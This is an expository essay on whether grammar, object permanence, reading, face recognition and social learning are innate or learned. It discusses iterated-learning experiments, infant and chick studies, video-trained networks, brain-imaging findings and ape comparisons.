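A rival account is that structure builds up as people pass a language on. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, calls this iterated learning, in which each person learns by observing someone who learned in the same way. Nobody hears every possible sentence, so a learner has to reconstruct the language from a sample. On this view, that limit, known as the poverty of the stimulus, is one of the causes of grammar. Regular patterns survive because people can work them out from a few examples, while arbitrary expressions disappear unless someone happens to hear them.

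Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith tested the idea with an invented language. It had names for 27 scenes, each showing one of three shapes in one of three colours making one of three movements. The first names were random strings of syllables, so knowing one name was no help in guessing another. The first participant studied about half of the scenes with their names and then named all 27. The researchers took these answers, mistakes included, and taught about half of them to the next participant. They ran four of these chains, each for ten "generations".

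The languages became much easier to learn because they lost most of their words, which the researchers had not expected. With so few words, the languages were not very useful. One ended with only two, and another used five for all 27 scenes, grouping them partly by movement and ignoring other differences.

In a later experiment, pairs of participants learned a language and then used it to tell each other which picture to choose. The researchers taught the resulting language to the next pair. This time the languages developed names with parts, such as a beginning for the shape and an ending for its texture. When the same pair kept using a language without passing it on, the names stayed largely arbitrary. In these experiments, names developed parts only when people used the language to communicate and newcomers had to learn it.

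One objection is that the participants already spoke languages whose words and sentences have parts. Kirby's team answered it with a computer model whose learners had only a general preference for simple descriptions, and the model produced the same three outcomes. Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, describes an experiment in which visual patterns became more structured as captive baboons copied them from one another, so the process does not require an innate system for language. But names with two parts are far simpler than the rules for forming questions.

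### How a weak bias can produce a universal pattern

Evolution might still have favoured children born with strong rules of grammar. Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016) modelled this possibility in *Culture Shapes the Evolution of Cognition*. The simplest version has two kinds of language, A and B. Each simulated learner inherits genes that set how probable A seems before the learner has heard anything. The learner then hears examples from the previous generation, a few of them misleading, and adopts whichever language now seems more probable. Learners who speak like their peers have more offspring.

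Suppose one learner starts by giving language A a probability of 0.51 and another starts at 0.99. If what they hear favours neither A nor B, both choose A, so a tiny bias has the same effect as a strong one. If they hear something 19 times more likely in B, the odds on A fall from about 1.04 to 0.05 for the first learner, who switches to B, and from 99 to about 5 for the second, who keeps A. The strength of the bias therefore matters when the evidence favours B. But once nearly everyone speaks A, learners rarely hear such evidence, so natural selection does little to preserve a strong bias and mutations weaken it.

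The model ended in the same state whether the first learners had no bias or could learn only A. Almost everyone spoke A, but the innate preference for it was very weak. Strong constraints evolved only when the researchers removed culture and let genes alone determine each learner's language. They concluded that "the strong nativist hypothesis for language is false".

This conclusion is too strong, because it depends on what natural selection rewards. Smith, one of the three, explains that models in which selection rewards fast learning can give different results. In one, a learner whose genes favour the right form 80% of the time needs 1.25 attempts on average to learn it, compared with two for an unbiased learner and five for a learner with the opposite bias. A strong bias is then an advantage as long as the language stays the same. Smith expects the human capacity for language to be a mixture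 of traits that evolved in different ways. The 2016 model also cannot rule out strong constraints that evolved for a purpose other than communication. It gives better support to the narrower claim that a feature found in every language need not reflect a strong innate rule.

### First and later generations of signers

If children are born with most of grammar, the first deaf children to live as a community should develop a fairly complete grammar, and later groups should add little. If grammatical structure comes only from passing a language on, homesigners should have almost none, the first community should have little, and each new group of learners should add more.

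The evidence from Managua counts against the first prediction, because the second group used shared reference more often than the first, and only the second group relied on it to work out who was involved. *Thematic roles* reports a similar pattern in Central Taurus Sign Language, which is also about 50 years old. Its first generation of signers had no consistent way to show who did what to whom, while the second and third did. But homesign counts against the second prediction, because homesigners use consistent orders and combinations like "that bird" before anyone has passed their system on. The first signers in Managua also already used word order to distinguish a person or animal from the object it acted on, though less consistently when the one acted on was also a person or animal.

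Kirby accepts that for a new sign language to develop, individuals must improvise and communicate with each other, and new learners must pick up what they produce. In one experiment, Kirby and colleagues had people invent gestures for 16 animations of a moving ball, then passed the gestures down chains of learners. The inventors almost always showed the ball's path and its manner of moving, such as rolling or spinning, in a single gesture. In some chains, later learners used separate gestures for the two, as the second and third groups of signers had done in Nicaragua.

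Transmission alone does not explain why the new grammar in Managua came from people who had joined by the age of ten, since Kirby's adult participants also made their small languages more regular. But their tasks were far easier than learning a whole language, and they had all learned a first language in childhood, which many of Managua's late starters had not. The accumulation account therefore works only if learners' abilities also depend on age, though those abilities could be general.

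The structures that appear before any transmission are the best candidates for being innate, though some may not be specific to language. Hearing adults who describe events using only gestures tend to order them similarly whatever language they speak, so the order may reflect how people think about events. Combinations like "that bird" inside a longer string of gestures are harder to explain this way and are the strongest evidence for nativism in the homesign studies.

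## What infants and newborn animals know about objects

A child old enough to invent gestures has already spent a year or more watching and handling things. To find out what people know before then, psychologists study babies who cannot yet talk or crawl. Much of this research is about whether babies know that an object still exists when they can't see it, an understanding called object permanence.

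The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that if someone covers a toy with a cloth, a baby younger than about nine months doesn't lift the cloth to get it. He concluded that for a baby this young, an object stops existing when it disappears. He thought babies gradually build the idea of a lasting object by acting on things and learning from the results.

But a baby might know the toy is there and still be unable to plan two actions in a row, moving the cloth and then reaching. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) therefore used a test in which babies only had to look.

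### The rotating screen

The 21 babies were about five and a half months old. Each sat on a parent's lap, facing a wooden screen that lay flat on the floor of a display box. The experimenters swung the screen up and away from the baby like a drawbridge, through 180 degrees, until it lay flat on the far side. Then they swung it back. They repeated this until the baby habituated, or became bored, which they defined as looking at most half as long over three consecutive trials as over the first three. This took about seven trials on average.

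The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it, and showed two events in turn. In the possible event, the screen turned 120 degrees, stopped where it met the box, and came back. In the impossible event, the screen turned the full 180 degrees, as if passing through the box, and came back to reveal the box still there. A mirror and a second screen with no box behind it produced the illusion.

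Babies tend to look longer at things that are new to them. These babies had already grown bored with the 180-degree turn, so if they had ignored the hidden box, they should have looked longer at the possible event, the new 120-degree turn. They looked longer at the impossible 180-degree turn instead. When the experimenters put the box to one side, out of the screen's way, 22 other babies showed no overall preference. Baillargeon and her colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden box is still there and expect solid things not to pass through each other.

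Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, found the same result at four and a half months. At three and a half months, only the babies who had habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event.

Susan Carey uses the 1985 experiment in a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. The babies in it were too young to have explored the world in the way Piaget described, so she infers that the concept of an object is innate. She also argues that nobody could build this concept out of sensations such as colours and shapes, because an object can exist unseen.

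The experiment alone shows, at most, what babies know by a certain age. It does not rule out learning, since a five-month-old who is awake for eight hours a day has had about 1,300 hours to learn by watching.

### Core knowledge and its rival

Carey and Elizabeth Spelke both include a system for objects among the core systems they propose. According to Cain, Carey thinks this system has an innate concept of a thing that persists whether or not anyone perceives it, and innate knowledge that such things move along unbroken paths. The system turns visual input into judgements about objects that the rest of the mind can use.

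In Carey's account, a central system with an innate concept of cause combines the core systems' results, so that a child can judge that a person made a ball move. People also learn richer theories, with concepts that no core system contains, such as whole number. Spelke gives cooperation as an example of going beyond the core systems. The agent system represents people acting on things, and the social system represents people sharing experiences, but neither can represent one person doing something with an object for both people's benefit. To represent that, a child has to combine the two systems, with the help of language.

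Rational constructivists think a general learning process soon replaces infants' innate theories. They can therefore say that the babies in the 1985 study had seen objects reappear from behind other objects so often that they had concluded the hidden objects had very probably been there all along.

Constructivists and nativists disagree about when children understand that someone can believe something false. In the usual test, a puppet puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another puppet moves the marble to a box. Most children under four say the first puppet will look for it in the box. Constructivists think children's theory of other minds changes at about four. Baillargeon and other nativists found signs of understanding at 15 months in tests that require no spoken answer. They attribute the younger children's mistakes to the difficulty of the question, much as Piaget's critics attributed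 infants' mistakes to the difficulty of reaching.

Children without siblings, and deaf children whose hearing parents sign poorly, tend to develop this understanding later. Constructivists take the delay as evidence that the understanding is learned. Cain suggests that these children may lack only knowledge of local customs and particular people. That is possible, but the marble test requires little such knowledge, so the delay fits the constructivist account better.

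When experience contradicts an early expectation about objects, a general learner should revise the expectation, while a core system should keep it.

### Do looking times measure surprise?

Some psychologists doubt that the babies were surprised. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, pointed out that babies sometimes prefer what is familiar, especially when they have not finished taking it in. The impossible event contained the familiar 180-degree turn, so the babies may have looked at it longer for that reason.

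They expressed the problem as a formula. Let *L* be a baby's general level of looking, *S* the effect of a change in the screen's movement since habituation, *B* the effect of a change in whether there is a box, and *P* the effect of impossibility. Each effect is added if it applies to an event and subtracted if it does not. For babies who have habituated to the 180-degree turn with no box, the predictions are:

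- impossible event: *L* − *S* + *B* + *P*
- possible event: *L* + *S* + *B* − *P*

The difference is 2*P* − 2*S*. Babies will therefore look longer at the impossible event if they are surprised (*P* is positive), but also if they merely prefer the familiar movement (*S* is negative). Researchers could not distinguish these explanations using the original pair of test events.

Bogartz and colleagues habituated each of 36 babies to one of three events and then showed every baby four events. The babies habituated to the 180-degree turn alone looked at the impossible event for 13.9 seconds on average and at the possible one for 18.7 seconds. This reversed the original result, though the difference was not statistically significant. Across all the babies, whether an event was impossible explained almost none of the variation in looking time. In a second experiment, babies who had seen the screen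 turn fewer times beforehand were more likely to prefer the familiar turn, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, reply that if babies preferred the turn because it was familiar, they should also have preferred it when the box was out of the way. Among the three-and-a-half-month-olds, those who habituated quickly had presumably finished taking in the turn, so the familiarity explanation predicts that they would not prefer it, but they did. Other experiments don't use habituation. In one, four-and-a-half-month-olds watched a hand let go of a box that then stayed where it was, either on a platform or in midair. They looked longer at the box in midair, but not if the hand kept hold of it.

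Margoni and colleagues also warn that showing babies more than two different test events can confuse them, which might explain why Bogartz and colleagues found nothing. But they give so many other possible reasons for failure, including too few trials, too many trials, tiredness and stress, that a negative result hardly ever counts against the theory. The failed repetition should therefore lower our confidence in the 1985 result, though only 12 of its babies had habituated to the original event.

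Paulus (2022) goes further and argues that infant psychology should give up the method, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on the method as a whole. It combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. The infants looked about 25% longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and 62 of the 76 studies found a difference in that direction. The average effect was small, at 0.29 standard deviations. It fell to 0.17 or 0.23, depending on how the researchers corrected for negative results that might have gone unpublished.

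Kunin and colleagues also compared this effect with infants' reactions to new sights. Infants who habituated faster reacted more strongly to new sights, but no more strongly to unexpected events. The two reactions therefore seem to have different causes, which is hard to explain if surprise is only a response to novelty. But the 76 studies did not include the rotating-screen experiment, which produced the method's most famous result, and many were about people's actions rather than objects. They therefore provide more support for the method than for that experiment's result.

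### Chicks raised in virtual worlds

This evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that babies learned about objects in their first months. Researchers can't control everything a baby sees from birth, but they can with chicks, which walk on their first day and need no parent. A chick becomes attached to the first moving object it sees, a process called imprinting, and tries to stay close to it, so researchers can hide the object and see where the chick goes.

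Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one in a chamber whose walls displayed a virtual room. For four days, eight chicks saw a single object that never went behind anything. Then, in tests, the object moved behind one of two screens and stayed there for two minutes. All eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen during the first minute. In a harder test, a screen slid in front of the object and then returned to its side of the room with the object hidden behind it. Seven of the eight still chose correctly.

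The second experiment tested whether experience could overturn the expectation. Four chicks grew up watching an object that always came out from behind the screen it had gone behind. For four others, it always came out from behind the opposite screen. Both patterns were perfectly predictable, and the chicks saw them thousands of times. When the object then went behind a screen and did not return, all eight chicks waited near that screen. The chicks raised with the unnatural pattern had failed to learn a simple rule for where the object would reappear.

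This is what the core knowledge view predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with a theory in which experience soon overwrites early expectations. But a chick that went to where it last saw the object would also pass the second experiment. The sliding-screen test makes that explanation less likely for the first experiment, since the object had disappeared in the middle of the room. The researchers did not use that test with the chicks from the unnatural world. The experiments also used few chicks, though each of the first eight completed more than 700 trials.

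Experience still affects chicks, since those that watched objects jump visibly from place to place in earlier experiments developed poorer object permanence. Wood and colleagues suggest that the expectation forms before hatching, when waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina. These waves are connected patches that move smoothly, much as objects do, and the chick's brain could learn from them through a simple rule that strengthens connections between cells firing in close succession. If so, chicks hatch with a specialised expectation produced by a fairly general learning process, which would make it hard to define "innate" as "unlearned".

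After seeing only one object, from a limited range of angles, chicks can also recognise it from new angles. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts this with machines that typically needed thousands to millions of labelled images. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) made a fairer comparison by training networks on simulated video of what a chick in the experiment would see. The networks learned from how images follow one another in time, as chicks do, and they too came to recognise the object from new angles. Efficient learning from one object is therefore weak evidence for an innate system of object recognition. The comparison did not test whether the networks would expect a hidden object to persist.

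### Networks that learn from video

Researchers have tested this expectation in networks trained on ordinary video. Earlier programs that predicted how objects would behave often had objects built in by hand. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used V-JEPA, a network from Meta that has no such component. During training, the researchers hid part of a video, and the network predicted an abstract description of the missing part rather than every pixel. The network learned to produce these descriptions, which can leave out unpredictable details.

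Researchers tested V-JEPA with a method adapted from studies of babies. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and measured how far each departed from its predictions. V-JEPA passed if the impossible video produced the larger error, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 98% on IntPhys, which tests the expectation that objects persist, keep their shape and move continuously, but only 66% and 62% on two broader tests. Untrained networks and a network that predicted pixels scored close to chance.

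Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding physics does not require built-in core knowledge. V-JEPA's bias towards abstract prediction clearly helped, but it is not specific to objects. A version trained on only 128 hours of video, far less visual experience than a five-month-old has had, scored over 70% on every principle in IntPhys. However, training repeated those 128 hours about 2,000 times, so the network processed the equivalent of 30 years of video.

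Later results were much worse. Florian Bordes and colleagues made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (2025), which uses more complex scenes to test permanence, continuity, solidity and whether objects keep their properties. Most of the models they tried scored at chance, while people were nearly perfect. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues tested whether a child's own view of the world would help. They trained V-JEPA on recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by three children for about two hours a week, and compared it with other networks.

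| Network or group | Training video | Score on *IntPhys 2* |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The same recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2, a larger successor | More than 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| People | – | 96% |

The network trained on tutorials had scored over 70% on the first IntPhys test, but that success did not carry over to harder scenes. Using thousands of times more video did not help either. Su and colleagues suggest that a network may also need information about its own movements, since a child can push a cup and see what happens. The recordings were also a small sample of what the children saw, and they began at six months, when the children were already older than most babies in the rotating-screen experiments.

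### What a machine's success proves about infants

V-JEPA's results on the first IntPhys test are good evidence that a network can learn object permanence from video without a built-in concept of an object, at least for simple scenes. They also weaken Carey's argument that nobody could build the concept out of sensations, although a nativist can reply that a network could predict where a ball will reappear without having the concept.

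But, as with grammar, showing that something can be learned does not show that babies learn it. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) argues that brains model the world from the start, rather than learning to do so by predicting patterns, and that this is why even mice learn quickly from little experience. V-JEPA's results cannot settle whether this is true of babies, because the model learned from thousands of repetitions that no baby gets. The chick experiments are better evidence because they used real animals and controlled what those animals experienced. They favour the view that an animal has an expectation about objects before it sees its first one.

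We can be less sure that people are born with the same expectation, because human babies are much less developed at birth than chicks. Baillargeon and her colleagues also thought their results showed that babies know one solid thing cannot pass through another, but V-JEPA did no better than an untrained network on tests of solidity, even the easier ones.

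## Reading, a skill too recent to have evolved

Objects have behaved the same way for as long as animals have had eyes, so evolution had plenty of time to prepare animals for them, but it had almost no time to prepare people for reading. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026), in *The reading brain*, date the invention of writing to about 5,000 years ago and note that literacy became widespread only in the last few hundred. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen conclude that writing is too new, and until recently had too few readers, to have influenced the human genome.

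Yet people who can read have a small area on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere that responds more to written words than to other images. Researchers call it the visual word form area, or the word area for short. Dehaene's lecture slides at the Collège de France show it in a similar place in readers of English, French, Hebrew, Japanese and Chinese. Damage to the area makes reading difficult. When doctors stimulate it electrically, patients have trouble reading words but can still name objects and faces.

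The brain's word area is a problem for both nativists and empiricists. Nativists often treat a specialised brain area, found in the same place in everyone, as a sign of an evolved system. The word area has both features but cannot have evolved for reading, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Empiricists have to explain why the area forms in the same place, because if the cortex were all-purpose learning tissue, we might expect its location to vary from person to person.

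### Before and after learning to read

In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned the brains of ten French six-year-olds about every two months, starting before their first year of school. During the scans, the children looked at words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies. At first they could read no more than seven words a minute, and no part of their visual cortex responded specially to words. Within two to four months of starting school, eight of the ten had a clear word area, in the same place as in adults. By the end of the year, the children read 33 words a minute on average.

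Adults who never learned to read lack the area, so age alone does not produce it. In *Word selectivity in high-level visual cortex and reading skill*, Kubota, Joo and colleagues (2018) found that only skilled readers had a region that responded more to words than to objects.

The neuroscientist Zeynep Saygin and colleagues looked for something that could predict where the word area would form. They scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. At five, the future word area responded no more to letters than to faces or made-up letters, although the nearby face area already preferred faces. They also traced the nerve fibres linking each point in this part of the brain to other regions. They worked out from ten of the children how connections at five related to responses to words at eight, then predicted an eleventh child's responses from that child's connections alone.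 They repeated this for every child.

The predicted word area was on average 1.3 millimetres from the real one. The connections accounted for about 70% of the reliably measurable variation in the scanned responses. They also predicted a child's word area better than other children's word areas did. The future word area had particularly strong links to regions that probably handle language.

Five-year-olds have seen plenty of print, which might have shaped these connections. Li, Osher and colleagues (2020), in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, therefore examined scans of 40 babies less than a week old. Activity in the language regions matched activity in the future word area more closely than it matched activity in the future face and scene areas. The match was no closer for the word area than for object areas, except in the parts of the language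 network that probably include Broca's and Wernicke's areas. Newborns have no word area to measure, so the researchers used its typical location in older people.

These studies suggest that inherited connections largely determine where the word area forms, and that learning determines what it responds to. Nobody has shown directly that the connections cause the area to form there, but the results from newborns make it unlikely that reading created the connections.

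Evolution must have favoured these connections for some other reason. Ghuman and colleagues suggest that the connections help people match a speaker's mouth shapes to sounds, and match objects to their names. Reading needs similar links, from letters to sounds and from whole words to meanings. People who have trouble sounding out unfamiliar words also tend to be poor at lip-reading, which fits this explanation. However, few studies have tested whether the two skills use the same pathways.

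### Neuronal recycling

Dehaene and Cohen explain this with the neuronal recycling hypothesis, which holds that people learn a skill evolution did not prepare them for by reusing brain circuits that evolved for something similar. For reading, these circuits recognise objects, have good access to language areas and receive fine detail from the centre of the visual field. Collège de France's *Recycling the visual brain for reading* (2006), another set of Dehaene's slides, describes the brain as "far from being a blank slate" and says that a new skill must find a "neuronal niche".

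The hypothesis predicts that scripts will be easiest to learn if they use shapes the visual system already handles well. *Universal Visual Features Might Be Necessary for Fluent Reading* gives the example of a table, whose legs meet its top in T-shaped junctions that are visible from almost any angle. Such junctions help people recognise objects, and letters contain them too. *Spontaneous Emergence of Legibility in Writing Systems* cites work by Mark Changizi and colleagues showing that the ways strokes meet in writing resemble the ways edges meet in natural scenes. In Scientific American's *Your Brain on Books*, Dehaene said that "culture evolved to be learnable by the brain". Scripts may have lost the shapes that readers found difficult, just as the invented languages became easier to learn as people passed them on.

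Recycling also explains why children often confuse "b" with "d". The visual system tends to treat mirror images as the same, which helps us recognise an animal from either side, but a reader has to learn to tell them apart.

Martin, Durisko and colleagues (2019), in *The VWFA Is the Home of Orthographic Learning*, tested Dehaene's suggestion that writing systems avoid pictures of faces and houses because the word area is poorly suited to them. They taught 12 English-speaking students an alphabet in which 35 pictures of houses stood for the sounds of English. After two weeks the students read about 21 words a minute, roughly as fast as a child in the first year of American school. The word area's response to the house alphabet had increased relative to its response to Korean letters, which the students had not been taught. The areas that normally respond to places showed no such change. Students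 whose word areas changed more also read faster.

This is evidence against a strict limit on what can serve as a letter, but a milder limit is still possible, because people read alphabets made of houses or faces more slowly than one made of Korean letters. The students could already read English, so some of the activity may have come from thinking of the English spellings. In people born blind, the word area responds to Braille, which suggests that its connections to language matter more than the shapes of letters.

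The other prediction is that reading competes with older uses of the same tissue. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* describes a comparison in which the word area responded less to faces in literate people than in illiterate people. But Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues did not see words take over tissue used for faces in the ten children they studied. The future word area had responded weakly to tools and hardly at all to faces, and it kept its response to tools after the children learned to read. They therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that words occupy tissue that is not yet strongly specialised and so prevent the face area from later expanding into it. Better readers had stronger responses to faces in the right hemisphere, as we would expect if reading limits the growth of face responses in the left.

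Reading fits Barrett's idea that people inherit a broad system that can form new specialised brain areas. The recycling hypothesis adds that where a new area forms depends on inherited connections. An empiricist can accept this because the system did not evolve for reading words, but such a system is less general than one that could place any skill anywhere in the brain.

### Whether face areas are innate

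Unlike reading, face recognition is old and useful enough for evolution to have favoured a special system for it. But nearly everyone sees faces from birth, so researchers have tried to separate the effects of evolution from those of practice by studying monkeys and people with unusual experience.

*Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017), by Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues, describes three macaques raised by humans who always wore welding masks. The monkeys saw no faces but otherwise had a rich visual life. They developed brain areas for other categories, such as hands, but not the face areas that ordinary monkeys have, and they looked at faces less than ordinary monkeys did. Arcaro and Livingstone think that animals look directly at whatever matters to them, so images of it repeatedly reach the parts of the cortex that handle central vision, and a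 specialised area forms there. If so, evolution need not have supplied a template of a face.

The experiment shows that face areas need experience to form or survive, but it does not show that all learning about faces is general. In an earlier study, *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008), Yoichi Sugita also kept infant monkeys from seeing faces. When later shown photographs, they preferred faces to other objects. This preference suggests an innate interest in faces and conflicts with what Arcaro's team found about where their monkeys looked. The disagreement is hard to settle because the later study had only three monkeys.

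In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face selectivity in the lateral fusiform gyrus*, N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) had people who were blind from birth feel 3D-printed faces, hands, mazes and chairs. Faces produced the strongest response in roughly the place where sighted people have a face area. These people had never seen a face, so Arcaro and Livingstone's explanation must be incomplete. Inherited connections may help determine where the face area forms, as they seem to for words. But blind people have touched faces and know what they are, so the result does not show that knowledge of faces is innate.

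Scans of infants limit how long any learning could have taken. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues cite a study of babies aged three to eight months whose brains responded differently to faces and places, but showed no clear preference for faces over objects. Heather Kosakowski and colleagues then scanned babies aged two to nine months with equipment designed for infants. *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway of infants* (2022) reported areas that responded more strongly to faces than to objects, bodies and scenes. Such areas evidently don't take years of practice to develop. But even a two-month-old has seen many faces, so a baby who is interested in faces and learns fast could still have developed them through learning.

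There is stronger evidence that the brain is innately prepared to develop face areas than that people are born knowing what faces look like. It is still unclear whether the learning itself is specific to faces.

### Specialised mechanisms inherited through culture

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks reading is a good model for much of the human mind. *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets* (Gerrans, 2023) explains the argument of her 2018 book. Children learn which letters go with which sounds through general processes, mainly associative learning. This learning produces a specialised mechanism with its own brain area, and the mechanism appears reliably in every generation as long as adults teach children to read. If the teaching stopped, the mechanism would disappear without any change in people's genes. Heyes calls such mechanisms cognitive gadgets and argues that imitation, understanding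 other minds and language are gadgets too.

Heyes's view includes powerful general learning mechanisms and small innate biases, such as a tendency to attend to faces, so it is not a blank-slate view. It differs from massive modularity over where the specialised systems come from. Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, explains why the usual choice between innate and learned fits such systems badly. A hummingbird's bill matches the flowers it feeds on because natural selection favoured genes for the right shape. Culture, like genes, can store information that helps people survive but that no individual could discover in a lifetime. A child who learns this information also inherits the results of a long process of selection.

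The case for imitation as a gadget is fairly strong. Psychologists long believed that newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues, but a large controlled study in 2016 found no evidence that they do. Babies stick out their tongues when they are excited, and a nearby face excites them. Another supposed sign of innate imitation was mirror neurons, cells in monkeys' brains that respond both when the monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. Some of these cells also respond to the sound of a food container opening, which suggests that the monkey has learned to associate the sound with the action. Heyes also reasoned that if imitation were innate, people should find it harder to learn to answer a movement with a different one than to copy it, but concluded from training experiments that people learn both in the same way.

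Nativists have a good reply about language. Hauptman, Liu and Bedny (2024), in *Built to Adapt*, agree that culture can give the brain new abilities, but argue that evolution prepared people for language in a way it did not for reading. Children learn to talk without lessons, but need explicit teaching to read. Deaf children who have no language to copy, known as homesigners, begin to create one, while attempts to teach language to chimpanzees have failed. Reading therefore shows that culture can produce a specialised mechanism, but not that language comes from culture too. A defender of Heyes could say that chimpanzees are worse at general learning, but that would not explain why homesigners produce structures their relatives almost never use.

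Hauptman and colleagues also think recycling is too narrow an account of human flexibility. Other animals have many of the specialised systems that people might recycle, but they do not learn to read or do algebra. The researchers attribute the difference to language, general reasoning systems in the frontal and parietal cortex, and a long childhood in which the brain is unusually easy to change.

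### Accumulated culture and the comparison with apes

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts more weight on what people learn from one another. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people can live almost anywhere mainly because each generation inherits and improves the knowledge of earlier ones, not because individuals are clever enough to work everything out. Researchers call this process cumulative culture.

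One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They began eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate, but did not prepare it in the traditional way, which reduces a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Both men wasted away and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but lacked the knowledge that the Yandruwandha had passed down over generations.

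This helps to answer the objection that nobody evolved a module for life in the Arctic. People there need to be good at learning from others who already know how to build a kayak, make warm clothing and hunt seals. Nobody needs enough general intelligence to invent all of these in one lifetime.

Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues (2007) tested a prediction of this kind in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a tool. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding pointing and copying a solution. If people simply have more general intelligence than other apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

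| Average score | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, but scored about twice as high on the social ones. The gap was widest on tasks that required learning a solution by watching someone. Henrich notes that most of the children got full marks on these and most of the apes scored zero.

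The result supports Henrich's view that learning from others is what sets young children apart. It is weaker evidence about adults, since children's physical reasoning improves greatly after that age, perhaps partly because of what others teach them. Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the comparison was unfair. The children had a parent with them and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes dealt with a human.

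The children's upbringing matters as well. *The role of socio-communicative rearing environments in the development of social and physical cognition in apes*, by Jamie Russell and colleagues (2011), compared apes raised in ordinary captivity with apes raised in close communication with people. The second group did better, especially on communication, and scored much like the children in Herrmann's study. This gives Heyes some support, because some of the children's advantage may come from two years of practice with people. It does not show that apes could build up a culture like ours, and the apes that did better had been raised by another species, whereas human children can learn from their own parents.

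Herrmann and Tomasello attribute the children's social skills to evolution. If they are right, a specialised ability explains much of what looks like general intelligence. A child who is good at following a teacher's attention and copying the teacher's actions can learn to prepare nardoo, build a kayak or read. By Margolis and Laurence's definition, this ability could be domain-specific because it responds only to social information, even though it lets the child learn about almost any subject.

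## What limits on working memory and mental arithmetic show

Most people who learned arithmetic at school can multiply 47 by 86 on paper. Many who try it in their heads forget a number partway through, although they know the method, because working memory can hold and manipulate only a small amount of information for a few seconds. Some writers take such limits as evidence that the human mind is not general, while others think it is general but limited by its working memory.

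One way to do the sum is to work out 47 × 80 and 47 × 6, then add the results.

| Step | What else the person must hold |
|---|---|
| 40 × 80 = 3,200 | 47, 86 |
| 7 × 80 = 560 | 47, 86, 3,200 |
| 3,200 + 560 = 3,760 | 47, and the 6 from 86 |
| 40 × 6 = 240 | 3,760, and the 7 and 6 for the next step |
| 7 × 6 = 42 | 3,760, 240 |
| 240 + 42 = 282 | 3,760 |
| 3,760 + 282 = 4,042 | – |

None of these steps is hard, but the person has to remember 3,760 while doing three small calculations that produce similar-looking numbers, and also keep track of which step comes next.

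To multiply 47 by 86 with a pencil, the person starts from the right. Six sevens are 42, so they write 2 and carry 4. Six fours are 24, and the carried 4 makes 28, which gives 282. They do the same with the 8 to get 376, shift it one place to make 3,760, and add that to 282. They never hold more than one carried digit in mind. The same method works for ten-digit numbers, though it takes longer. The paper stores the intermediate results, but all the knowledge of arithmetic still comes from the person.

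### How much people can hold

The best-known estimate of this capacity is "seven, plus or minus two", from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, writes that Miller noticed similar numbers in three kinds of task. When people heard a single tone and had to say which of several learned pitches it was, they were reliable only with up to about seven pitches. They could repeat a list of about seven random items in order, a measure called memory span. They could also judge the number of objects without counting, up to about seven. Miller suspected the resemblance was a coincidence.

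Miller's more lasting conclusion was that memory holds a limited number of chunks, meaning units that the person already knows. The letters FBICIAUSA are three chunks to someone who knows the abbreviations FBI, CIA and USA, but nine to someone who has never heard of them. Miller reached this conclusion by comparing memory for digits and words. Engineers measure information in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A random digit carries about 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23, while a word chosen at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10. If memory held a fixed number of bits, someone who could repeat seven digits could repeat only two such words, but people can repeat nearly as many words as digits.

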